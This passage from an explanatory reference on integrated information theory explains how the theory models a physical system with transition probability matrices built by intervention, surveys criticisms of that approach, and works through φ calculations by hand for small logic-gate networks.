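# How Integrated Information Theory Models a Physical System: Units, Interventions and Transition Probability Matrices

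## From a circuit to a table of probabilities

Integrated information theory (IIT) is a theory of consciousness that the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced in 2004 and has since revised several times with colleagues. They intend it to determine whether any physical system in a given state is conscious, how much, and in what way. IIT starts from experience, whereas most research on consciousness starts from the brain and looks for activity that accompanies experience. In *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2023) list five properties they attribute to every experience: it exists for whoever has it, it is specific, it is a single whole, it has definite borders, and it has structure. They then require the physical basis of an experience to have the same five properties, restated in terms of causes and effects. For instance, its parts must act on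 one another, and even the least damaging cut between them must weaken those effects. According to IIT, an experience is identical to the structure of causes and effects within a set of parts that meets all these requirements.

A test of this kind depends on a system's internal structure, and two circuits with quite different structures can turn the same inputs into the same outputs. *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness* (Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi, 2014) describes two networks that perform the same function, one with feedback loops and one whose signals only run forwards. Under IIT, the network with feedback counts as conscious. In the forward-only network, no later part ever affects an earlier one, so a cut that blocks backward influence changes nothing, and the network counts as unconscious. The preprint of *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) applies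 the same point to digital computers, which might emulate every function of a conscious person and still, because of their physical organisation, experience nothing, or nothing like what a person does. The original motive for this approach came from the brain. *Integrated Information in Discrete Dynamical Systems* (Balduzzi and Tononi, 2008) notes that the cerebellum has more neurons than the thalamocortical system (the cortex and the thalamus, which exchanges signals with it), yet only the thalamocortical system is essential for consciousness. Thalamocortical neurons also stay active early in the night, when consciousness fades. Since neuron counts and firing levels therefore seem to be the wrong measures, IIT focuses on how the parts affect each other.

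### Units, states and updates

To apply the theory, a researcher first needs a description of the system that records those effects. The description begins with units, which are the smallest parts of a model that an experimenter can set and observe separately. The choice of unit is open at the outset. *Glossary of IIT Terms* (Grasso, Juel and colleagues, 2024) mentions neurons, the molecules that make up a neuron, and even sets of cortical areas. Each unit has a finite number of states, and in the current theory it has exactly two, on (1) and off (0).

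The substrate is the full set of interacting units under study. Its state is the list of all its units' states at one moment, so a substrate of *n* two-state units has 2ⁿ possible states. Time advances in discrete steps called updates, in which all units change to their next states simultaneously. The present state alone determines the probability of each possible next state. Balduzzi and Tononi call such units memoryless and suggest that an update might take milliseconds.

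A logic gate is a device that turns on or off according to a fixed rule about its inputs. Logic gates make convenient units because their rules are short. With two inputs, an OR gate turns on if at least one is on, an AND gate if both are, and an XOR ("exclusive or") gate if exactly one is.

### Three gates, eight rows

The running example has three logic gates. A is an OR gate reading B and C, B is an AND gate reading A and C, and C is an XOR gate reading A and B. Oizumi and colleagues introduced these gates inside a six-unit network and held the other three units fixed. *PyPhi* (Mayner, Marshall and colleagues, 2017), which describes the standard software for IIT calculations, analyses the three gates on their own. In both papers, A is currently on and B and C are off, a state written 100 in the order ABC.

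Applying all three rules to the old values gives the state that follows 100. A has both inputs off, so it turns off. B has only one input on, so it stays off. C has exactly one input on, so it turns on. The state 100 therefore leads to 001. Updating A first and then computing C from A's new value would describe a different system, in which 100 leads to 000.

The remaining rows go the same way:

- From 000, no rule turns anything on, and the network stays at 000.
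- From 010, B switches on both A and C but lacks the inputs to stay on itself: 101.
- From 110, A stays on because of B, B goes off for want of C, and C stays off because both its inputs are on: 100.
- From 001, A turns on because of C, B lacks A, and C has no input on: 100.
- From 101, A stays on, B now has both its inputs, and C has exactly one: 111.
- From 011, A turns on, B goes off for want of A, and C stays on: 101.
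- From 111, A and B stay on, and C goes off because both its inputs are on: 110.

Together, the eight results make up the network's transition probability matrix (TPM), a table that gives the probability of every next state for each state the units can be set to. Here is its short form, in which each entry is the probability that one unit will be on after the update.

| Units set to (ABC) | A on next | B on next | C on next |
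|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 010 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 110 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 001 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 101 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 011 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 111 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The table has eight rows and three columns, for a total of 24 entries. The rows follow PyPhi's convention, in which the first unit changes fastest. Every entry is 0 or 1 because these gates are deterministic. If C's gate produced the wrong output one time in ten, the row for 100 would be 0, 0, 0.9.

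### The long form, and when the short one will do

The long form has a column for each whole next state, which makes 8 by 8, or 64 entries.

| Set to ↓ / next → | 000 | 100 | 010 | 110 | 001 | 101 | 011 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 010 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 110 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
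| 001 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 101 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 011 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 111 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The row for a state shows where it leads, and the column shows which states can lead to it. The row for 100 has a single 1, in the column for 001. The column for 100 has 1s in the rows for 110 and 001, so only those two states can lead to 100. The columns for 010 and 011 contain only zeros, so no state leads to either. IIT uses both directions because it requires a system to undergo effects as well as produce them.

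The long form grows much faster than the short form. For *n* two-state units, the long form has 2ⁿ × 2ⁿ entries and the short form has 2ⁿ × *n*, so ten units need 1,048,576 entries in the long form and 10,240 in the short form.

Adding probabilities converts the long table into the short one, and multiplying converts the short one back. In an example from Grasso and colleagues, two noisy units, A and B, are both off. The long table gives a probability of 0.81 that both stay off, 0.09 that only A turns on, and 0.01 that both turn on. A's entry in the short table is the probability that A turns on, which is 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.10. In the other direction, each unit has a 0.9 chance of staying off, so the probability that both stay off is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

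That multiplication is valid only under conditional independence, which means that, given the present state of the whole substrate, each unit's next state is independent of the others' next states:

p(next state | present state) = p(A's next state | present state) × p(B's next state | present state) × …

Suppose instead that two units both follow one hidden coin toss. The long table gives 00 and 11 a probability of one half each. The short table gives each unit a probability of one half of being on. Multiplying these probabilities yields one quarter for each of the four states, including 10 and 01, which never occur. The short table doesn't record that the units always agree. For two-state units, the two forms are equivalent exactly when conditional independence holds. The three perfect gates satisfy this condition because their present state fixes every outcome, leaving no chance variation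 for the units to share. IIT assumes the condition in general, because it holds that units influence one another only from one update to the next, not within an update. PyPhi returns an error for any long table that violates the condition.

### Watching and setting

The phrase "into which someone can set the units" matters in the definition of a TPM because the probabilities must come from interventions, meaning that someone sets a unit's state from outside. Probabilities that come from observation can be different. Suppose one person in a household switches on the radio and the kettle together every morning. A lodger who kept notes for a month would find that the kettle is almost always hot when the radio is playing, and could write down a probability close to 1. But if the lodger turned on the radio at midnight, the kettle would stay cold. The observed probability reflects the other person's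 habit, so the lodger has to intervene to learn whether the radio heats the kettle.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl devised a notation that distinguishes imposing a state from observing it, and IIT uses this notation. An entry in the TPM is p(next state | do(*u*)), the probability of the next state after someone imposes the state *u* on the units.

An observer who only watches the three-gate network can miss most of its table. If the network starts in state 100, it alternates between 100 and 001 forever, so the observer sees only two of the eight rows and never sees B turn on. A different circuit, in which A copies C, C copies A and B is permanently off, would produce the same record. Setting both circuits to 101 distinguishes them, because the gates go to 111 while the copying circuit stays at 101. No state leads to 010 or 011, so those two rows stay blank however long the observer watches,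 unless the network starts in those states or someone sets it to them.

In principle, researchers can fill in the table by setting the substrate to each possible state, letting one update pass, and recording the result, with many repetitions if the units are noisy. In practice there are too many states, and Grasso and colleagues concede that nobody can carry out the full procedure on a brain. Researchers can instead write down a rule for each unit, giving its probability of turning on for every combination of inputs, and calculate the table from the rules. The resulting table predicts the outcomes of interventions that nobody has performed, and it is only as accurate as the rules. The examples that Albantakis and colleagues work through are, as they point out, very simple simulated networks and not models of actual substrates.

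### How the table entered the theory

IIT used interventions before it used transition probability tables. In *An information integration theory of consciousness*, Tononi (2004) divided a set of elements into two parts, replaced the outputs of one part with independent noise, and measured how varied the other part's responses were. He then repeated the procedure in the opposite direction. The noise was meant to capture every effect that one part could have on the other, including effects that never occur while the system runs undisturbed. This first version, IIT 1.0, dealt with stationary systems, whose statistics stay constant over time, and its measure did not depend on the system's current state.

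Balduzzi and Tononi introduced discrete time, logic gates and a definite present state in IIT 2.0. One of their examples is a network of three connected AND gates that has just entered the state 001. They impose each of the eight possible earlier states in turn and find that only 110 leads to 001. Being in 001 therefore rules out seven of the eight possibilities, which gives 3 bits of information. Four earlier states lead to 000, so entering that state gives only 1 bit.

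That calculation covered only causes. In IIT 3.0, Oizumi and colleagues added effects and defined the TPM as the matrix obtained by perturbing a system into all its possible states. IIT 4.0 (2023) makes the TPM the formal starting point of the analysis and uses the do-notation to define it. The later steps of the analysis have changed more than the TPM has. *Integrated Information in the Active Inference Framework* (2026) traces the differences between versions mainly to two choices: how to measure the difference between a whole system and a divided one, and what to count as the divided one.

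The most recent change, introduced in *Intrinsic cause-effect power* (Mayner, Marshall and Tononi, 2025), keeps the table but requires a system to have more than one possible next state. Under the revised formula, a perfectly deterministic system, such as the three-gate network with faultless gates, has a φₛ of zero, where φₛ measures how far a system's causes and effects depend on its being a whole. Positive values for deterministic circuits in the earlier literature were calculated with the earlier formula. *System-level nonequivalence between integrated information and expected free energy* (2026) uses the revised one.

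### Three views of the table

The table for three idealised gates can be worked out by simple arithmetic. Researchers disagree about what such a table can establish about a real object, and this reference compares three positions. Tononi and his colleagues hold that a complete table, filled in by intervention, fully describes what exists physically and is therefore the right basis for judgements about consciousness.

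In *Integrated information theory*, Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026) are sympathetic to much of the theory but deny that real matter determines such a table. For many ways of dividing a brain into parts, what happens next depends on the past as well as the present state, so a row that specifies only the present state has no unique probabilities.

Another objection comes from computational functionalists, who hold that consciousness depends on the computation a system carries out, and that the physical wiring matters only as a means of carrying it out. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) contrasts this view with IIT, which allows two systems to pass through the same sequence of overall states and still differ in integrated information. For a functionalist, if one machine is conscious, a second machine that runs the same computation is conscious too,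 even if its transition probability table is different.

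## The theory's case: what can be set and observed is all there is to model

Tononi and his colleagues hold that a complete transition probability matrix for a physical system's smallest units describes everything physical about the system. Their argument, like the rest of IIT, starts from experience.

People can't doubt that they are having an experience, since doubting is itself an experience. Their experiences also contain regularities, such as finding the same room after closing and reopening their eyes. *Only what exists can cause* (Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues, 2022) accounts for such regularities with three assumptions. Realism is the assumption that things exist whether or not anyone experiences them. Physicalism is the assumption that the test of their existence is whether they reliably "take and make a difference", meaning that other things affect them and they affect other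 things. Atomism is the assumption that an explanation should ideally start from the smallest units that pass this test. The paper presents all three as inferences to a good explanation, not as proven claims. Solipsism, the view that only one's own experience exists, explains none of the regularities, though it may be impossible to refute.

### To exist is to take and make a difference

IIT adopts operational physicalism, in which "physical" refers only to what an observer can establish by manipulating things and watching the results. This is narrower than the usual physicalism, which holds that everything consists of the particles, fields and forces that physics describes. A rock counts as physical because a person can push it and because it dents the ground where it lands. Nobody can push a distant star, so astronomers have to infer its causal powers from those of things within reach.

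In *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, Albantakis and colleagues trace the idea to Plato's *Sophist*, in which a speaker grants real existence to anything that can either affect something else or be affected. IIT requires both. If a model of a circuit includes an indicator lamp that the gates switch on and off but that influences none of the other units, the lamp fails this test within that model.

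The test concerns what a unit could do as well as what it is doing. Albantakis and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated network of five units. If one unit happens to be off, all five still belong to the set that IIT identifies as a substrate of consciousness. If the experimenters fix that unit permanently off, the set shrinks to four. The pattern of activity is the same in both cases, so distinguishing them requires a table that also covers states the network is not currently in.

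### No separate entry for mass, charge or laws

Tononi and Boly (2025), in *Integrated Information Theory: A Consciousness-First Approach to What Exists*, hold that a substrate's cause-effect power "is simply its transition probability matrix", with no need for properties such as mass and charge or for laws that govern them. Physicists describe an electron partly by its charge, which they measure by placing the electron in a field and seeing how it moves. An IIT model includes the results of all such tests without adding a property to explain them.

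Philosophers call a property dispositional if it consists in what a thing would do under certain conditions, as fragility does, and categorical if it concerns what the thing is like in itself. Tononi and colleagues maintain that every categorical property is ultimately dispositional, because anyone can check only conditional probabilities of the form "if I do this, I see that". They also hold that a law of nature adds no further fact to a complete table of these probabilities, because the table already contains every outcome the law would predict. The law may still describe a pattern in the table concisely.

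One advantage of this position is its simplicity, which Albantakis and colleagues list among the marks of a good explanation. It uses only conditional probabilities, without adding properties or laws. But the table of probabilities doesn't explain the patterns in it. Any two electrons repel each other in the same way, and in a bare list of outcomes that uniformity looks like an enormous coincidence.

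Tononi and Boly have a principle meant to explain why the table is the way it is, the principle of becoming, with the slogan "powers become what powers do". The states that occur change the probabilities in the table, and the changed probabilities then influence which states occur next. This seems to mean that the table has a history, which creates another difficulty. If past events can alter the probabilities, what happens next depends on both the present state of the units and which table currently applies, and the second is a physical fact that the units' states leave out.

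### Why start from the smallest units

Atomism is meant to prevent omissions. A table for whole neurons may miss effects that depend on individual ion channels, the pores through which charged particles enter and leave a cell. A table for the channels would include those effects, and a researcher could calculate the neurons' behaviour from it. The reverse calculation is impossible because many arrangements of channels can correspond to the same state of a neuron.

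In IIT, atomism determines only where the analysis should begin. It does not commit the theory to the view that the smallest things are the most real. The units of a conscious system may turn out to be neurons or groups of neurons, if the system is more integrated at that scale.

Tononi and Boly also assume finitism, meaning that the whole physical substrate has a finite number of units. They need both assumptions because IIT requires repeatedly selecting a maximum or a minimum, such as the most integrated of several overlapping systems. With infinitely many candidates or ever finer units, there might be no maximum. These assumptions don't come from physics. IIT assumes discrete units, states and updates based on its own first principles. Tononi and colleagues acknowledge that physicists haven't settled whether the ultimate constituents are particles or fields, or whether nature is discrete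 or continuous.

### The formulas and the assumption of completeness

In the notation of *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, *U* is the substrate, *u* is its present state, *ū* is its next state, and Ω is the set of all its possible states. The TPM is:

T ≡ p(*ū* | *u*), for every *u* and *ū* in Ω

For the three-gate network, Ω has eight members and T is the table with 64 entries. Mathematicians call this kind of object a Markov kernel, as do Sergeant-Perthuis, Yan and colleagues (2024) in *Integrated Information Theory (IIT) with Simple Maths*. A Markov kernel does not specify how often each present state occurs. To calculate how often a given transition occurs, one must multiply the kernel by a separate distribution over present states. IIT's calculations use a distribution in which every state is equally likely.

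Albantakis and colleagues then equate observing a state with imposing it:

p(*ū* | *u*) = p(*ū* | do(*u*))

The two sides of this equation can differ, as in the radio and kettle examples, so equating them is a substantive assumption about the model. The justification is a further assumption that the description of the substrate is complete. A complete description must give a probability for every state, including states that the substrate never enters when left alone. For the equation to hold, the model must also include any hidden factor that influences both the present state and the next one.

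A numerical example illustrates the second requirement. Let H stand for a household's morning habit, R for the radio and K for the kettle, each either on or off. H never changes, and at every update it sets both R and K to its own state. R has no effect on K. Half of all households have the habit.

An observer who waits for one update and then watches only R and K finds that whenever R is on, K is on next, a probability of 1. An experimenter who switches on R in randomly chosen households finds K on next in only half of them, a probability of 0.5. The equation therefore fails for a model that contains only R and K. It holds once the model includes H, because K then comes on with probability 1 if H is on and 0 if H is off, regardless of R's state or how it was set.

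### Two ways to obtain a table

The direct method, setting the units to every possible state and recording what follows, works only for small systems because larger ones have too many states. The number of trials per state is manageable. If the true value of an entry is 0.9, for example, 100 trials will estimate it with a standard error of 0.03. But forty two-state neurons have about 1.1 trillion joint states. At 100 trials per state and ten milliseconds per trial, the experiment would take about 35,000 years.

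The alternative is to write a rule for each unit and calculate the table. In many of their simulations, Albantakis and colleagues use units that follow a logistic function, a smooth S-shaped curve. Off counts as −1 and on as +1. Each input's state is multiplied by the weight of its connection, and the products add up to a total, *x*. The probability that the unit will be on next is:

p(on) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*kx*))

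Here *k*, often set to 4, determines how sharply the unit responds. Suppose two units, A and B, each give a weight of 0.25 to their own state and 0.30 to the other's. If both are on, *x* is 0.55 and *kx* is 2.2, so each has a probability of 0.90 of being on next. The theory assumes that the units respond independently, so the probability that both will be on is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The other rows are calculated in the same way.

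| Units set to (AB) | A on next | B on next | Both on next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| 01 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| 11 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.81 |

IIT counts these numbers as interventional probabilities, even though nobody set any unit's state to produce them. This is because A's rule gives A's response to each combination of inputs, however those inputs came about, so it also applies when an experimenter imposes them.

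The rules themselves can be wrong. If a researcher estimated the weights from recordings of A and B while a third unit was driving both, the table would list the resulting correlations as effects of A and B on each other. Researchers can check for such errors by manipulating a manageable sample of the real units and comparing the results with the model's entries. If they match, there is some reason to trust the rest of the table. Otherwise, the model needs revision.

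### What the authors concede

Albantakis and colleagues acknowledge in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* that in practice a causal model "will be neither complete nor atomic", but they expect it to capture the features relevant to what the researcher wants to explain. In an endnote, Tononi and Boly say that only idealised systems can be described completely, and that work on realistic ones has to rely on assumptions, heuristics and approximations.

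Clinical research shows how large the gap is. To calculate the perturbational complexity index, a measure inspired by IIT, researchers stimulate a patient's cortex with a magnetic pulse and measure how complex the electrical response is. The index has distinguished conscious from unconscious states very successfully. The pulse is an intervention, but it leaves most neurons in whatever state they were in, so the procedure doesn't fill in even one row of a TPM for the brain.

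Although these concessions appear in asides and endnotes, they weaken the argument for relying on the table alone. That argument was that a complete, atomic table leaves nothing out. An incomplete table may leave out something that matters, and in the household example, omitting one unit changed a probability from 0.5 to 1. A researcher can reply that the model includes everything relevant, but would need an independent way of knowing what is relevant.

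### From "experience exists" to "existence is cause-effect power"

IIT's first axiom is that experience exists. Its first postulate is that the physical basis of experience must have cause-effect power. Yurchenko (2024), in *Integrated Information Theory 4.0 is both Weakly Panpsychist and Strongly Dualist*, argues that the step between them "conflates two different notions". He accepts that experience exists in Descartes's sense, known immediately without further evidence. He also accepts, as a near-tautology, that whatever lacks physical existence, such as a number or a ghost, can't cause anything in the physical world. But he rejects the inference from the existence of experience to physical existence. In his view, consciousness exists from its own perspective and the brain exists from an observer's, and IIT turns the first kind of existence into the second by postulate.

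Yurchenko draws two further criticisms from this. The first is that IIT's proponents argue in a circle when they defend free will, because they assume that consciousness has causal power, which is what they needed to show. The second is that IIT is dualist, because it separates things that exist for themselves from things that exist only for an observer, a boundary its proponents call "the great divide of being".

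Tononi and Boly respond to the charge of dualism by denying that there are two things to connect. In their view, experience is existence in the primary sense, and "physical existence" is a conscious observer's way of describing what exists through manipulations and their results. The identity between an experience and a cause-effect structure is meant to explain the experience in these physical terms. They also don't present the postulates as logical consequences of the axioms, and they say that a postulate, unlike an axiom, can be denied without absurdity.

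This is a reasonable answer to the claim that IIT confuses the two notions, since the theory distinguishes them openly. The answer doesn't settle whether cause-effect power is the right physical counterpart of existence. An earlier argument, in Scholarpedia's article on the theory, is that there is no point in assuming that something exists if nothing can affect it or if it can affect nothing. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness* makes the same point by asking what it would even mean for a thing to exist without any causal power. *IIT's Scientific Counter-Revolution* (2021) points out that the Scholarpedia wording, taken literally, makes cause-effect power necessary for a system to exist.

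IIT needs more than the claim that nothing exists without causal power. Someone could accept that claim and still believe that an electron's charge is a real feature of the electron that explains its behavior. The table would then be accurate but incomplete. Proponents can answer that no experiment could detect the extra feature, so the simpler theory should leave it out. That answer works well for electrons but less well for experience, because according to IIT itself, people know their own experience exists without testing its effects. Support for the postulate therefore has to come from the theory's success in explaining and predicting experience, and a critic who doubts that success has no separate reason to accept that the table is a complete description.

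## From the table to a verdict: logic-gate networks worked by hand

Once researchers have a transition probability matrix they treat as complete, IIT gives them a fixed procedure for deciding whether the substrate is conscious. They find the cause and the effect that the present state points to most strongly, then measure how much of that cause-effect power disappears when they separate the system's parts. This amount is the system's score, φₛ. A candidate system qualifies as a substrate of consciousness only if it scores higher than every other candidate that shares units with it. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* provides the formulas below, though a later revision changes the last of them. In the gate examples, the candidate system is the whole substrate, so there are no outside units.

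### Intrinsic information

Let *s* be the system's present state and *e* a possible next state. The intrinsic effect information of *s* about *e* is:

effect ii = p(*e* | *s*) × log₂ [ p(*e* | *s*) / p(*e*) ]

The term p(*e* | *s*) is an entry in the table. The term p(*e*) is the average of the column for *e*, which is the chance of getting *e* after setting the system to a state picked uniformly at random. The logarithm, called informativeness, measures, in doublings, how far *s* raises the probability of *e* above p(*e*). The factor in front, called selectivity, is p(*e* | *s*) again. IIT takes the state *e* with the largest product of the two as the system's effect.

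For a possible earlier state *c*, the formula is similar:

cause ii = p(*c* | *s*) × log₂ [ p(*s* | *c*) / p(*s*) ]

Informativeness here still measures, forwards in time, how far *c* raises the probability of the present state *s*. Selectivity is calculated backwards, as the probability that the system came from *c* given that it is now in *s*. By Bayes' rule, this probability equals the entry for *c* leading to *s* divided by the sum of the column for *s*.

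The product is measured in ibits (intrinsic bits), which are bits weighted by a probability. The weighting matters when a system contains noise. A gate that reliably copies its own state has an effect ii of 1 × log₂(1 / 0.5) = 1 ibit. If we add a second unit whose state is random at every update, with equal odds of 0 and 1, the pair can specify a joint state with a probability of at most 0.5, against a chance level of 0.25. Its effect ii is therefore 0.5 × log₂(0.5 / 0.25) = 0.5 ibits. Informativeness alone would stay at 1, but selectivity lowers the ii of a system that includes units it does not control.

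### Two gates that copy each other

In the simplest integrated circuit, gates A and B copy each other. The state 00 leads to 00, 10 to 01, 01 to 10, and 11 to 11. Suppose both gates are on.

The state 11 leads to 11 with probability 1. Only one of the four rows leads there, so the chance level is 1/4 and the effect ii is 1 × log₂ 4 = 2 ibits. On the cause side, 11 is the only state that could have preceded it, so selectivity is 1, informativeness is log₂ 4, and the cause ii is also 2 ibits.

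To find out whether the two gates specify these states as a whole, the researcher divides the system into two or more parts. For each part, the researcher cuts the connections coming in from the other parts, the connections going out to them, or both. IIT calls the result a directional partition, *θ*. Cutting a connection means replacing it with noise. The receiving unit's new probability is the average of its old probabilities over all states of the cut inputs, with its intact inputs left as they are. Multiplying the units' new probabilities gives the partitioned probability of the whole state, p_θ, and the losses are:

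effect loss = p(*e* | *s*) × log₂ [ p(*e* | *s*) / p_θ(*e* | *s*) ]

cause loss = p(*c* | *s*) × log₂ [ p(*s* | *c*) / p_θ(*s* | *c*) ]

The two losses have the same form as ii, except that the partitioned probability replaces chance. A negative loss counts as zero. The score for a partition, φₛ(*θ*), is the smaller of the two losses, because IIT requires both causes and effects.

Two gates allow three distinct cuts. If noise replaces the connection from A to B, then B comes on with probability 1/2 while A still comes on for certain. The probability of 11 falls from 1 to 1/2, and each loss is log₂ 2 = 1 ibit. Cutting only the connection from B to A gives the same result. Cutting both connections lowers the probability to 1/4, and each loss is 2 ibits.

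IIT doesn't simply take the smallest of these. It first divides each score by the number of connections that the partition could cut, whether or not the circuit actually has them:

N(*θ*) = sum over all parts of (units in the part) × (units whose connections to that part the partition cuts)

Marshall, Grasso and colleagues (2022) prove in *System Integrated Information* that N is also the largest score any system could have under that partition. Averaging over one two-state input can at most halve a unit's probability, so each cut connection adds at most 1 ibit to the score. The ratio φₛ(*θ*) / N(*θ*) is therefore the partition's score as a fraction of its largest possible score. The partition with the lowest ratio is the minimum partition, and the system's φₛ is that partition's score before dividing by N.

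| Connections replaced by noise | N | φₛ(*θ*) in ibits | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B to A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 2 | 2 | 1 |

All three ratios are equal. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* resolves such ties by taking the partition with the largest undivided score, so the pair has a φₛ of 2 ibits.

IIT searches for the least damaging partition on the principle that nothing exists more than the least it exists. It breaks ties by a different principle, that what exists is what exists the most, and here that choice doubles the score. The tie-breaking rule also means that a small change in the network can change the score abruptly. If B copies A correctly only 99 times in 100 and A still makes no errors, the tie disappears because cutting the connection from A to B now has the lowest ratio, and φₛ falls from 2 to 0.98 ibits.

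The value of 2 does have some support, though. *System-level nonequivalence between integrated information and expected free energy* proves that, in a ring of three or more equally reliable copying gates, the minimum partition always cuts exactly two of the actual connections. A perfect ring of any such length therefore scores 2 ibits without the tie rule, and the tie rule gives the two-gate ring the same score. A ring of three is also stable, since the same 1% error in one gate lowers its score only to 1.97. The jump seems to be peculiar to very small, symmetrical circuits, which are the ones people can work out by hand.

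### Two gates that copy themselves

If A and B each copy their own state instead, every state of the system leads to itself. With both gates on, the state 11 leads to 11 with probability 1, against a chance level of 1/4, and has only one possible predecessor, so ii is 2 ibits on each side, as before.

But neither gate's next state depends on the other gate, so replacing the connection from A to B with noise changes nothing. The partitioned probability is still 1, so both losses are log₂ 1 = 0, and φₛ is 0.

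The two circuits have the same row for 11 and differ only in the rows for 10 and 01. Those rows affect φₛ because the partitioned probabilities are averages over several rows, including rows for states the system may never enter.

The zero applies to the pair as a single system. A one-unit system has no parts to separate, so its φₛ equals its ii, and each self-copying gate has a φₛ of 1 ibit on its own. Under the 2023 formulas, the circuit contains two one-unit substrates of consciousness and no two-unit substrate.

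### Why a system that is not strongly connected scores zero

Like the self-copying pair, any system that is not strongly connected has a φₛ of zero in every state, however reliable its units are. A system is strongly connected if a signal from any unit can reach every other unit by following the connections in the direction they point.

If the system is not strongly connected, some unit X can't reach some unit Y. X and every unit it can reach form one part. No connection leaves this part, because X could reach the target of any such connection, so the target would already be in the part. Y is outside, so the rest of the system is not empty. The partition that cuts only the connections from the first part to the rest therefore cuts nothing, so every probability stays the same and both losses are zero. Since no score can be negative, this partition's ratio of zero is the lowest possible. Any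 partition that ties with it also has a ratio of zero, and hence a score of zero, so the system's score is zero whichever partition the tie rule selects.

The argument depends on one-way cuts. Suppose A copies itself and B copies A, with both on. If researchers could cut connections only in both directions at once, they would make B equally likely to be on or off, find an effect loss of 1 ibit and a cause loss of 0.5, and conclude that the pair was integrated. Cutting only B's outputs shows that B contributes nothing to A. Marshall and colleagues introduce directional partitions because a part that can't affect the rest of a system has no role in specifying the state of the whole.

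Even simple circuits often fail to be strongly connected. There are six three-unit networks in which every unit copies exactly one unit and is copied by exactly one unit, and only two of them form a single loop. *System-level nonequivalence between integrated information and expected free energy* gives the fraction for *n* units as 1/*n*, so nine out of ten such networks with ten units have a whole-system score of zero. Smaller loops inside them can still score above zero when evaluated as separate candidates.

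Strong connectivity isn't sufficient for a positive φₛ, however. Suppose A copies B, and B is an AND gate that reads A and its own state, so each unit can reach the other. In state 00, B will stay off whatever A does, because B's own input is already off. Replacing the connection from A to B with noise therefore leaves the next state, 00, certain, so the effect loss and φₛ are both zero. In state 11, B depends on A, each one-way cut loses 1 ibit, and φₛ is 2. The wiring and the table are the same in both cases, so the difference in φₛ comes only from the present state.

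### The three-gate network in state 100

In the running example, gates A (OR), B (AND) and C (XOR) each take the other two as inputs, so the network is strongly connected. A is on and the others are off.

The state 100 leads to 001 with probability 1. No other state leads to 001, so the chance level of 001 is 1/8. The effect ii is therefore log₂ 8 = 3 ibits, the maximum for three units.

The cause side is weaker. Two states, 110 and 001, lead to 100. Each has a selectivity of 1/2, and the chance level of 100 is 2/8, so both have a cause ii of 1/2 × log₂ 4 = 1 ibit. When causes tie, IIT takes the one that gives the higher integrated information, but here both give the same result.

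The next step is to partition the system. Three units can be cut in 22 distinct ways, and the most informative cuts replace all the inputs of one or more gates with noise. The calculation for each gate only requires counting how many of its four input combinations give the required output.

On the effect side, the OR gate must turn off, which happens for one input combination in four. The partition lowers the probability of turning off from 1 to 1/4, so the effect loss is log₂ 4 = 2 ibits. On the cause side, the gate must have come on to produce the present state, which happens for three input combinations in four. The cause loss is 1/2 × log₂(4/3) = 0.2075 ibits. The cause loss is the smaller of the two, and the partition can cut two connections, so the ratio is 0.2075 / 2 = 0.104.

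The AND gate must turn off on the effect side and must have turned off on the cause side. Each happens for three of the four input combinations. The effect loss is log₂(4/3) = 0.415 and the cause loss is half that, the same ratio as for the OR gate.

If noise replaces the inputs of both gates, the cause-side probability is 3/4 × 3/4 = 9/16. The cause loss is 1/2 × log₂(16/9) = 0.415. Four connections are cut, so the ratio is again 0.415/4 = 0.104.

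| Gates whose inputs become noise | N | Effect loss | Cause loss | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 2 | 2.000 | 0.208 | 0.104 |
| AND | 2 | 0.415 | 0.208 | 0.104 |
| OR and AND | 4 | 2.415 | 0.415 | 0.104 |
| XOR | 2 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| All three | 6 | 3.415 | 0.915 | 0.153 |

The other 17 partitions cut a gate's outputs, isolate a gate completely, or leave one or two connections intact in some other arrangement. Their ratios are all at least 0.14. For example, cutting A's outputs to B and C gives a ratio of 0.25 if the cause is 110 and 0.5 if it is 001. The partitions in the first three rows therefore tie for the minimum, and the tie rule selects the third. The φₛ of the three-gate network in state 100 is 0.415 ibits.

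The network specifies its next state with the full 3 ibits but scores only 0.415 for integration. Part of the drop comes from the two possible causes, which halve every cause loss. The rest comes from the OR and AND gates, which would have given their present outputs three times out of four even with random inputs. The XOR gate's output, by contrast, is equally likely to be 0 or 1 once noise replaces either input, and cutting the gate does more damage per connection.

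The tie rule again doubles the score, from 0.2075 to 0.415. The three partitions tie because an idealised OR gate turns on exactly as often as an idealised AND gate turns off. The three gates together must still score higher than every pair and every single gate among them before we can reach a verdict.

### The revised formula

Mayner and colleagues add a further limit. They rename the earlier quantity ii "intrinsic specification" and introduce "intrinsic differentiation", which is −log₂ p(*e* | *s*) for the effect and −log₂ p(*c* | *s*) for the cause. A system's ii is now the smallest of these four numbers, and:

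φₛ = the smallest of the cause loss, the effect loss and ii

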